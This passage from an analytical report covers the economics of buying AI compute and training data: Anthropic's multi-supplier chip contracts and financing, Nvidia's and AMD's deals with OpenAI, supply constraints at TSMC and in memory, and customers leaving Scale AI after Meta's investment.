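| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only after a serious breach by Microsoft | yes |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | to 2033 | not reported | not reported |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | to 2034 | not reported | not reported |

These contracts total about $644 billion. The rest presumably includes data-centre deals such as the $50 billion Fluidstack deal mentioned in The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*. AMD has also agreed to supply up to 2 gigawatts, which Anthropic expected to be worth more than $20 billion.

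Most of Anthropic's spending goes to two of the four chip families, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. Broadcom makes TPUs for Google, so the Broadcom and Google contracts both pay mainly for TPUs. SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda rent out Nvidia chips, and Microsoft probably supplies mostly Nvidia chips too. Including AMD's $20 billion, TPUs make up a little over 40% of the spending, Nvidia chips a little under 40%, Trainium about 17% and AMD 3%. Dollars are a rough measure of capacity, but Google and Nvidia both look pivotal because the other chip families couldn't replace either soon.

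Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Its third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. Kahn reported that most customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to companies that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would shift some of its risk to them. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expects Anthropic to make a profit within a quarter or two and then return to losses. thezvi is more optimistic and thinks Anthropic will need even more computing power than it has ordered.

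### Moving the work doesn't stop the bill

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Suppose its minimum with Google for a year is 100 and it is on course to spend exactly that. AMD offers to do a fifth of the work for 12 instead of 20. If Anthropic accepts, it still owes Google 100 and also owes AMD 12. If it had been on course to spend 120 with Google, it could move the extra 20 to AMD and save 8. Four chip families therefore give Anthropic bargaining power only over spending above its minimums.

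New capacity is the largest part still open to negotiation. The $125–150 billion of TPUs for 2028 to 2031 is outside the commitments, and Anthropic may buy them from Google or other providers. In August it agreed to rent about 460 megawatts from Nscale for six years, according to TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reported that the two companies were later discussing another $45 billion contract. Anthropic can use each of these purchases to make suppliers compete, because it can show that its software already runs on their rivals' hardware.

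The Google and Microsoft contracts do not come up for renewal until 2033, and the Amazon contract until 2036. By then, suppliers will have replaced today's chips several times.

Anthropic can also switch capacity it has already paid for between serving customers and training models. In October 2025 it was using a million Trainium 2 chips, mostly to serve customers. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic trained models on some of them in the evenings and paused the training during the day, when customers came back. This gets more work out of each chip without changing what Amazon charges.

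Moving work this way should also help Anthropic in a dispute. Downing reported that serving customers took less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026. If one supplier's capacity became unavailable during a dispute, Anthropic could move customers to its other chips and postpone research. This option raises its disagreement payoff, but postponing research would still hurt Anthropic because competitors would continue theirs.

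### The SpaceX lease

The lease with SpaceX, whose AI business xAI develops the rival Grok models, is the main exception to these long commitments. Under the original May 2026 deal, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. It paid less in the first two months, and the total came to nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Further agreements have since raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion. Infobae reports that notice can be given only from March.

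At the original fee, 90 days' notice would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion, a small fraction of the lease's full value. If the market price of Nvidia capacity fell by 20%, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowered the fee to $1 billion a month. The threat would be credible because Nscale, Lambda and Microsoft offer the same family of chips, so Anthropic would have to change little of its software.

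However, the original terms gave SpaceX the same right to leave, according to its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. If prices rose by 20%, SpaceX could ask for $1.5 billion a month, and Anthropic would have 90 days to find a replacement in a market already short of chips. SpaceX might also want the capacity back for itself, since it was training Grok 5 in Colossus II when it signed. The lease therefore protects Anthropic if computing becomes plentiful but exposes it if the shortage gets worse, while the take-or-pay contracts do the opposite.

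### Whether four chip families lower the price

The analysts quoted by Mint disagree about how much Anthropic's flexibility threatens Nvidia. Moorhead thinks it puts Nvidia's pricing power at risk, because a buyer with three other chip families can bargain harder, though he points out that Anthropic continues to spend billions on Nvidia capacity. Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology doubts that Nvidia is at much risk soon, because its chips, networking and software are still better. Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC sees a benefit in supply, since Anthropic suffers less if Nvidia can't deliver.

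Outsiders can't settle this from prices. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attached several contracts to its filing but blacked out details such as the price of a group of chips. Nobody has published what a similar buyer with only one chip family pays, either.

The best available evidence is discouraging. When demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's contracted capacity, the company bought $5 billion of computing on short-term deals, which it told investors currently cost much more than long contracts. All four chip families were available to it in principle, but it needed capacity immediately and had to pay what sellers with spare machines asked.

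The position could change quickly. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, has compared GPUs to airline seats: they cost little to run once bought, so prices collapse when there are too many. If that happened, Anthropic could make suppliers compete for new contracts, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimums it agreed to during the shortage.

Competition may also affect terms other than price. When AMD won its contract to supply Anthropic, it agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt that finances Anthropic's chips. Luria thinks it had to do this to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its own customers' financing. If he is right, Anthropic's ability to use either company's chips helped it get the guarantee.

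### Suppliers that are also shareholders, resellers and rivals

Anthropic has become less dependent on any one chip but more dependent on the big cloud companies for sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let their customers buy Claude through existing accounts, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

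The fees have grown too. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, while sales through the three clouds were roughly $7.8 billion. If the clouds had received the whole increase, it would equal about 35 cents per dollar of those sales. Other partners received some of it, so the true figure is probably lower. The fees are still large enough that a cloud could give Anthropic a discount on chips and recover the money from its share of the sales.

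The three companies also sell models that compete with Claude, and they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might favour their own models. While chips are scarce, the more immediate danger may be that a cloud provider gives its own AI teams chips first, since a discount would not make up for chips arriving six months late.

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so both have a good reason not to ruin the company. A dispute that halved Anthropic's value would cost Amazon more than $50 billion. Amazon's stake is worth about as much as the minimum Anthropic owes it over ten years.

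The stakes do much less to keep prices down. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic, so if it overcharges Anthropic by $100, it bears about $9 of the loss and comes out $91 ahead. An ordinary supplier would gain the full $100, so Amazon has almost as much incentive to overcharge.

Amazon has more influence over Anthropic's purchases through the money it has yet to provide than through its shares. It will release up to $15 billion in blocks of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. If Anthropic took less capacity from Amazon than planned, it could lose cheap finance as well as the capacity, which adds to the cost of switching. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon's shares carry no votes, that it has no board seat and that its stake can't exceed 12%, so it can't use the shares to influence purchases directly. Google can make $30 billion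 of funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo.

Anthropic has responded with a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, in which other companies provide the land, power and daily operation of data centres and Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, UA.News' summary of a Fortune report, says the aim is to rely less on suppliers that are also competitors. Under this plan, a cloud company couldn't reassign the machines to its own teams. But Anthropic will still have to pay rent even if it doesn't need the machines, and it will still depend on Google to design the next TPU.

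### Chips bought with the supplier's money

Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can pay Broadcom up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. It can't use the notes to raise cash or to pay anyone else. Interest is normally 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years.

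If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would turn $1 billion into $1.9 billion over the same period, and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, also a summary of Fortune's reporting, notes that conversion would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The normal rate isn't unusual, since thezvi found Anthropic's junior debt trading at around 8.5%. The restriction on use matters more for bargaining, because a lab that is short of cash might choose Broadcom's chips over cheaper ones from AMD in order to pay later.

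Broadcom also supports a $63 billion lease announced on 26 October. A new company will borrow from banks and investors, buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company will sell the equipment, and Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if the new company owed $60 billion and sold the equipment for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs riskier collateral than Nvidia chips because fewer companies could use them.

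Google has made a similar promise on some of the buildings and will support the loans if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* concludes from these arrangements that financing probably won't limit the growth of frontier computing soon. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School worries that the guarantees make individual lenders safer while concentrating the risk elsewhere in the financial system. The guarantees also give Broadcom and Google a reason to renegotiate with Anthropic if it gets into serious trouble, since both would lose money if the payments stopped. Anthropic can't use this to get a better price while it is financially healthy, because suppliers know it wouldn't choose to default.

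Anthropic told investors that selling shares could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. In November it sold about $79 billion of shares, before fees. With that money, it can buy from whichever chip company makes the best offer, even one that won't lend to it. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, so suppliers provided about a quarter of the total from both sales.

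## Nvidia and its rivals: buying or building a second source of AI chips

Nvidia, one of the suppliers that bought shares in Anthropic, has room to offer its customers better terms. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8%, which means that products it sold for $100 had direct costs of about $25. A buyer with a good alternative should be able to get some of the other $75.

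Nobody has a precise figure for Nvidia's market share. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, reports that one firm, presumably Nvidia, has 95% of the market for AI processors, but this probably covers only chips that companies sell to others. It can't be Nvidia's share of all AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five big technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and found that Google had the most, mainly because of its TPUs. Google must therefore have owned at least 14% of the total, much of it in chips that Nvidia didn't make.

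### What a buyer gives up by leaving

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, which most of them learned on. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts mentions of chips in AI research papers, projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of them this year. These counts are a poor guide to sales, but they show which chips new engineers already know how to use.

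Some models also run better on Nvidia's chips than on rivals' chips. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed parts of a model to fit an Nvidia chip, and that TPUs struggle to run it. To switch chips, a lab with such a model might have to redesign the model as well as rewrite its software.

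Networking also makes it harder to switch chip suppliers. Nvidia sells complete systems, including the switches and cables that let up to 72 chips work closely together, while Google can link 9,216 TPUs. Software that divides a model among chips depends on how they are connected. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025) reports that Google's racks are about three times the standard width and that its cooling equipment comes from companies that had supplied only Google, so some data centres would also need structural changes.

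Nvidia also reserves manufacturing capacity long before it needs it. Its commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier. A rival with equally good chips may still be unable to make enough of them.

### Did OpenAI save 30% without using a TPU?

In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball claimed in SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7* that a lab could get better terms from Nvidia without leaving it. They wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia chips before deploying any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* described this as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated by threatening to switch.

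Patel and colleagues thought Nvidia was buying shares in AI labs instead of cutting prices because price cuts would lower its margin and alarm its investors. Their 30% figure came from applying their own model of the cost of owning and running the chips to OpenAI's arrangements with Nvidia.

A simple calculation gives almost the same figure. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, or 29% of the roughly $34 billion that analysts then estimated the computing equipment for a gigawatt would cost.

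But Nvidia would get shares in return, so the 30% figure is right only if those shares are worth nothing. If OpenAI buys equipment for $34 billion and sells its own shares to Nvidia for $10 billion, it needs only $24 billion from elsewhere, but its existing owners give up part of the company. If another investor would have paid $10 billion for the same shares, OpenAI saves nothing. If the best other offer was $8 billion, it saves $2 billion, or about 6% of the equipment's price.

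The saving also probably couldn't apply to all of OpenAI's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long cloud contracts. An investment tied to new equipment doesn't reduce the rent on those contracts.

Nvidia had a reason to invest in OpenAI besides the threat of TPUs. OpenAI needed outside money to buy so many chips, so financing it would increase Nvidia's sales even without a rival. TBPN Digest's summary says Meta was seriously considering TPUs but couldn't get a similar deal because it was a large public company. If the threat to buy TPUs had been enough alone, Meta should have been able to get a comparable concession in some other form.

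OpenAI may also have used TPUs already. *OpenAI turns to Google's AI chips to power its products, source says*, a June 2025 Reuters story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that OpenAI had begun renting them, although Google was withholding its most powerful ones. SemiAnalysis may have meant that OpenAI hadn't yet used them on a large scale.

Later events also make the figure look too high. Nvidia had warned in a financial filing, quoted by Wccftech, that it might never sign a definitive agreement for the $100 billion. In February 2026 it joined SoftBank and Amazon in a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026). TensorFeed, a less reliable source, puts Nvidia's contribution at $30 billion. Spread over the same 10 gigawatts, $30 billion would be about 9% of the equipment cost, even if the shares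 were worthless. SoftBank doesn't sell AI chips, so its participation suggests the shares were worth roughly what investors paid.

Nvidia's margin shows that it did not cut prices for all customers, but it could still have given one customer a discount. The margin was 73.4% in the quarter before the claim (NVIDIA, 2025) and slightly higher a year later. Cutting every price by 30% would have reduced it to about 62%. If OpenAI's chips made up a tenth of Nvidia's sales, a 30% discount on them would lower the overall margin by less than one percentage point.

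Nvidia has offered OpenAI a great deal of financing, probably partly to keep OpenAI from moving to other chips. Nobody has shown that this saved OpenAI anything close to 30%.

### OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs

By October 2026 OpenAI intended to buy TPU chips from Google, but the terms weren't final, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). The report relied on one unnamed person. Neither the price nor the quantity is public. Oracle, which already supplies OpenAI, said on 27 October that it would also offer TPUs through its cloud. Google's parent company expects most of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements in 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI to purchase Google TPU chips as AI infrastructure demand surges* (2026), so OpenAI may have to wait.

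TPUs had become a better alternative since the original claim. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Anthropic would pay Google $1.60 an hour for each TPU it rented, about 41% less than the hourly cost of Nvidia's GB300. The cost per calculation also depends on how much of its theoretical speed a chip achieves. Patel and colleagues assumed the GB300 would achieve 30% in training, and calculated that the TPU would match its cost per calculation at 19%. If Anthropic's engineers got the TPU to 40%, each calculation would cost less than half as much as on the GB300.

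These were modeled estimates for a lab that employed former Google engineers. TBPN Digest reported in December 2025 that other customers, who used standard software, then got less for their money from TPUs than from Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis later published the first independent results for running models on the latest TPU, which delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. But those chips are older than Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

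OpenAI planned to buy from Google despite the extra engineering work, which suggests that Nvidia's price was still too high for some of OpenAI's work or that Nvidia could not supply enough chips.

### Sponsoring a rival

OpenAI had already agreed in October 2025 to help AMD catch up with Nvidia by deploying 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting with 1 gigawatt in 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of AMD, at a fixed price of one cent each.

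OpenAI gets that right in instalments. The first vests, meaning OpenAI can use it, once OpenAI has deployed the first gigawatt. Later instalments require more deployments and a higher AMD share price, with the last price target at $600. Vesting also depends on other milestones, which the companies have mostly kept private.

The shares covered by AMD's warrant were worth over $35 billion at the time of the agreement, or about $6 billion per gigawatt. At $600 a share they would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The warrant therefore works like a rebate that grows as AMD's share price rises.

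AMD takes little risk if OpenAI doesn't buy the chips, because the shares don't vest. If OpenAI buys them but AMD's share price stays flat, OpenAI misses the instalments with higher price targets and has paid more for the chips than it expected. It also has to spend money on software for AMD's chips before it knows how many shares it will get. If OpenAI gets all the shares, AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares. If it gives a customer 10 new shares for almost nothing, each share falls from 10 to about 9.1. Existing shareholders still gain if the customer's business adds more than 100 to the company's value.

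TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis's Doug O'Laughlin* (2025) reports that purchases by OpenAI's partners, such as Oracle, also count towards the warrant. This helps OpenAI, which rents most of its chips. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI arranged to use 457 megawatts of AMD capacity from the cloud company TensorWave for six years. If that capacity also counts, it will provide nearly half of the first gigawatt.

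The US Air Force had to pay GE to develop an alternative fighter engine, whereas AMD is paying OpenAI to become a customer. AMD already had a chip but needed a prominent lab to prove that it worked at scale. OpenAI will also profit if AMD sells more chips to other labs, so it has a reason to help improve AMD's software even though those labs can use it too.

The warrant can also make it expensive for OpenAI to give up AMD, the alternative it created to bargain with Nvidia. If OpenAI needed to deploy one more gigawatt to receive shares worth $6 billion, Nvidia would have to undercut AMD by more than $6 billion on that gigawatt to win the order.

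AMD has since made deals with two other developers.

| Buyer | AMD chips | AMD's side of the financial deal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025) | 6 gigawatts | gives a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta (February 2026) | 6 gigawatts | gives a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic (2026) | up to 2 gigawatts | buys up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares |

Meta's warrant also vests in stages as AMD ships chips and AMD's share price rises. Anthropic's deal is less generous than it may look beside the other two, because AMD gets Anthropic shares for its $5 billion. AMD bears the risk that those shares fall, while Anthropic gets cash it can spend on AMD's chips or anything else. Anthropic may have had to accept a smaller concession because AMD had already signed two of the largest buyers and no longer needed to prove that such companies would use its products.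 This fits the theory that a buyer should ask for concessions while the supplier is still trying to win acceptance, though Anthropic also ordered less and may have preferred cash.

OpenAI has used the same method with Cerebras, a smaller company that designs AI chips. According to a report quoted on SemiWiki, OpenAI will spend more than $20 billion on Cerebras servers over three years and receive warrants whose number can grow with its spending.

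### Building a chip in-house

Google's TPU shows what an in-house chip can achieve and how long it takes. Google realised in 2013 that it would have to double its number of data centres to use AI widely, and the first TPUs went into production in 2016. For years the chips mainly served Google's search and advertising systems. According to Patel and colleagues, the sixth generation came close to the speed of Nvidia's H100 but arrived two years after it. The seventh nearly matched the next Nvidia generation and arrived about a year after it.

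Patel and colleagues estimated that a seventh-generation TPU cost Google about 44% less to own and run than a chip in an Nvidia GB200 server, while its theoretical speed was only about 10% lower. Google has trained its Gemini models entirely on TPUs, so it could keep developing them during a dispute with Nvidia.

Google still depends on Broadcom, which helps design the TPU and takes a large margin on it. TBPN Digest reports that Google brought in MediaTek, which charges less, to work on one version of the next-generation TPU. But MediaTek had less expertise in networking, and supporting a second partner took up engineers' time and increased the risk of delays.

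OpenAI is also working with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI from the second half of 2026 through 2029, a plan the companies announced in October 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*. Richard Ho, who used to work on TPUs, runs OpenAI's chip team. OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeno, in June 2026 and said it would start using it before the end of the year. The planned TPU purchase doesn't mean the project has failed, since it will take time to produce and tune the new chips in large numbers.

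The number of chips needed to make such a project worthwhile depends mainly on how the chip's performance compares with Nvidia's. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion developing a chip and its software. Each chip then costs $20,000 to make, including the design partner's margin, while Nvidia charges $40,000. If the two chips do the same work, the lab saves $20,000 on each one and recovers its investment after 100,000 chips. If its own chip does only 60% as much work, the lab needs five of them to replace three from Nvidia. It saves about $6,700 for each Nvidia chip it replaces, and has to replace 300,000 to break even. If its chip does half as much work, the lab saves nothing and never recovers its investment.

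The lab also has to predict what its models will need, because it must design the chip years before using it in large numbers. Analysts at Creative Strategies conclude that custom chips become more attractive as a company's workload becomes steadier and larger. But scale doesn't guarantee a successful chip programme. Patel and colleagues described Microsoft's programme in 2025 as struggling, although the company was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips.

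### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia has responded to these alternatives mainly with investments and guarantees. At the end of October 2026 it held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies, including $65.5 billion mostly in private companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). It has also guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion.

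Critics say that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. If it invests $10 billion in a lab that spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue, although the lab may have no profitable use for the chips. Nvidia's finance team rejected this in November 2025, in a statement reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* (2025). The team said that Nvidia had invested $3.7 billion in private companies that quarter, or 7% of revenue, and that these companies got most of their funding and income from others. The guarantees and the much larger investments since then make that defence less convincing. Still, most of Nvidia's revenue can't come from its own money, because more than half of its data centre sales in the latest quarter were to the largest cloud and internet companies, which have big businesses of their own.

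The investments could tie buyers to Nvidia. Under the original OpenAI plan, Nvidia would have paid OpenAI as it deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia chips, so a gigawatt of AMD chips would have earned OpenAI nothing from Nvidia. Like Broadcom's notes for Anthropic, this could make a cheaper rival less attractive to a lab short of cash. The commentator M.G. Siegler thought the investment would make OpenAI's need for its own chips less urgent.

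OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence against this view. Nvidia called itself a "preferred" partner, which left OpenAI free to use others, and within weeks OpenAI announced its agreements with AMD and Broadcom. It has since added Cerebras and started negotiating with Google. The Ohio guarantee may restrict it more, because Nvidia presumably expects its own systems to fill the campus, and 20 years is much longer than the useful life of a chip.

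The money also gives OpenAI some power over Nvidia. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent in Ohio, Nvidia could lose up to $105 billion, almost as much as its current quarterly revenue. O'Laughlin argues, according to TBPN Digest's summary, that OpenAI is making commitments with so many suppliers that a funding crisis would become a problem for all of them. Like Broadcom's and Google's guarantees for Anthropic, this power would help only in a crisis.

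The effect on smaller cloud companies is probably stronger. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia-backed clouds, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, had a clear incentive to avoid TPUs, AMD's chips and even other companies' network switches. These clouds want early deliveries of Nvidia's newest chips as well as its money. A lab may therefore find several clouds competing to rent it the same Nvidia chips and hardly any that offer TPUs. This helps explain why Google agreed to guarantee Fluidstack's rent.

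### The suppliers behind every chip

A lab that buys from Nvidia, AMD and Google has three chip suppliers, but they rely mostly on the same manufacturers. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips for all three, as well as for Amazon and OpenAI. Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* claims that every major custom chip uses the same generation of TSMC's technology, that the factories producing it are full and that demand is about three times supply. Introl sells data centre services, so the demand figure is best treated as a rough indication.

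The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed close to the processor so that data can move quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor, and TSMC does much of this too. A shortage at any of these stages can stop finished chips from reaching the lab.

Suppose there is enough memory for 100 chips, and Nvidia has reserved enough for 70 and AMD enough for 20. A lab that normally buys 30 chips from Nvidia threatens to buy them all from AMD instead. Even if AMD abandoned every other customer, it could supply only 20. Nvidia could sell other buyers any chips the lab turned down, so it has little reason to lower its price. The threat would help the lab only if AMD had reserved more memory months or years earlier.

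Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments make this problem worse for its rivals. Multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase in these commitments. About $203 billion of the total falls due in Nvidia's next financial year, roughly February 2027 to January 2028. Nvidia has also said it may pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. This could increase the total supply of memory in a few years, but Nvidia has first claim on much of it.

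A shortage also raises the price of every alternative. If memory adds $5,000 to the cost of an Nvidia chip and the same to an AMD chip, a lab can't avoid the increase by switching. Nvidia is absorbing some of these costs on existing orders, which is why it expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January. It plans to revise its prices in the following financial year to recover part of the cost. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, avoided a direct answer when asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips.

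A second chip family can still help in a shortage if its designer has secured its own supplies. It also protects a lab against a faulty Nvidia design or a decision by Nvidia to favour another customer. But it offers little protection if an earthquake in Taiwan or an export dispute stops production at TSMC. Under the pivotal-supplier test described earlier, TSMC would be pivotal for almost every frontier lab, however many chip companies the lab used.

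### What would happen in a glut

The market for AI chips can change quickly. Renting an Nvidia H100 cost around $8 an hour at its peak in early 2024 but fell to a low of $1.96 in late 2025, according to the consulting firm BCG. By April 2026 the price had risen about 35%, to $2.64. The H100 was an old chip by then, and old chips normally get cheaper as newer ones arrive, so the increase suggests that computing power was scarce.

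These figures are a rough guide to what a large lab pays. BCG found that different indices can give very different prices for the same chip on the same day. Chips of the same type also differ in networking, location and reliability, and large customers negotiate privately. There is clearer evidence of scarcity in data centres, where BCG reports that only 1% of space was vacant and that customers had reserved about 92% of new capacity before it was built.

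Labs may also be willing to pay more for computing than before. SemiAnalysis estimates that the margin on running models for customers has risen from below 40% to above 70%. When a lab can earn more from an hour of computing, its supplier can charge more before the lab decides not to buy it.

All this could reverse if companies build too much, as Ken Griffin warned in the comments reported by Mint. Suppose a cloud company spends $0.50 an hour to run a chip and needs another $1.50 an hour to recover what it paid for the chip and the building. The company won't buy more chips unless it expects to charge at least $2 an hour. Once it owns them, it is better off renting out an idle chip for $0.60 an hour than leaving it unused. If several companies have idle chips, they have a reason to undercut each other until the price approaches $0.50.

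A lab could then use alternatives that are worthless today. Even a small cloud with a few thousand spare chips could compete for a short contract, and a lab whose software runs on several chip families could choose among all of them. Only labs with work they hadn't already promised elsewhere would benefit fully.

Nvidia's bargaining position could also become much weaker. The products it sold in the quarter to October cost it about $29 billion, and at that rate its supply commitments would last more than three years. It would use them up sooner if sales grew by 75% in its next financial year, as it expects. If sales stopped growing, it would still have to pay for the memory and factory capacity it had ordered, so it would gain by selling chips at any price above the remaining cost of making them.

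## Training data: what happened when Meta bought into Scale AI

A lab may have to wait years for a second source of chips, but Google took only a few days to start moving its data work away from Scale AI in June 2025. Meta, one of Google's main competitors in AI, was buying 49% of Scale. Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, and Scale hadn't raised its prices or changed its product.

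### What developers buy

The simplest product is a label, such as a worker's note that a photo shows a bicycle or that a message is abusive. Suppliers also sell practice environments, expert-written answers for a model to imitate, and rankings, in which a worker picks the better of two answers from the model. A single expert annotation can cost up to $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

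Changing supplier can be harder than it looks when the data consists of rankings of answers. The lab uses the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the main model to produce high-scoring ones. In the standard method, the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 0 means they should choose each equally often, and a gap of 1 means they should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

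Suppose one supplier's workers prefer short answers to long ones 73% of the time. A new supplier instructs its workers differently, and they choose each equally often. If the lab combines the same number of rankings from each supplier, short answers win about 62% of the time, and the log-odds in their favor fall from about 1 to 0.47. The lab may end up with a wordier model and not know why.

Finished data are easy to take to another supplier, because they are just files. The workers are fairly easy to replace too, since most are freelancers who can sign up with several companies. TIME (2025) reported that Scale had hired more than 240,000 of them. It takes longer to rebuild the rules for difficult cases, the workers' practice in applying them and the records of whose work is reliable.

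Protecting confidential information is the hardest part of changing or adding data suppliers. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* lists unreleased model outputs, safety data, marking schemes and research plans among the things that labs hand over. When a lab leaves a supplier, the supplier's staff still know these details, and every new supplier has to learn some of them. A second source of data therefore makes the lab less dependent on the first but adds another place from which its secrets could leak.

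### How quickly the customers left

Meta announced the deal on 12 June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*) for non-voting shares in Scale (Axios, 2025, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*). At Scale's previous valuation of $13.8 billion, the stake would have cost about $6.8 billion. Meta probably paid much of the difference to get Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, who left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" unit.

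By the next day, five sources had told Reuters that Google planned to leave. Google was Scale's largest customer and had spent about $150 million there in 2024. It had talked to several of Scale's rivals that week and wanted to move all its key contracts. Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and one source said Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's finance chief said her company would keep working with Scale. Within a week, however, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out the work.

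OpenAI's departure is weak evidence that Meta's stake drove customers away. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and that OpenAI was already winding down the work because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale had also left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open (Jackson, 2025, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). Google's departure is stronger evidence, because Google had planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024 and probably wouldn't have left completely without the Meta deal.

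Two of Reuters' sources said that the structure of data-labelling contracts allowed a quick exit. Google had also spent more than a year adding other suppliers, so it didn't have to start looking for them in June.

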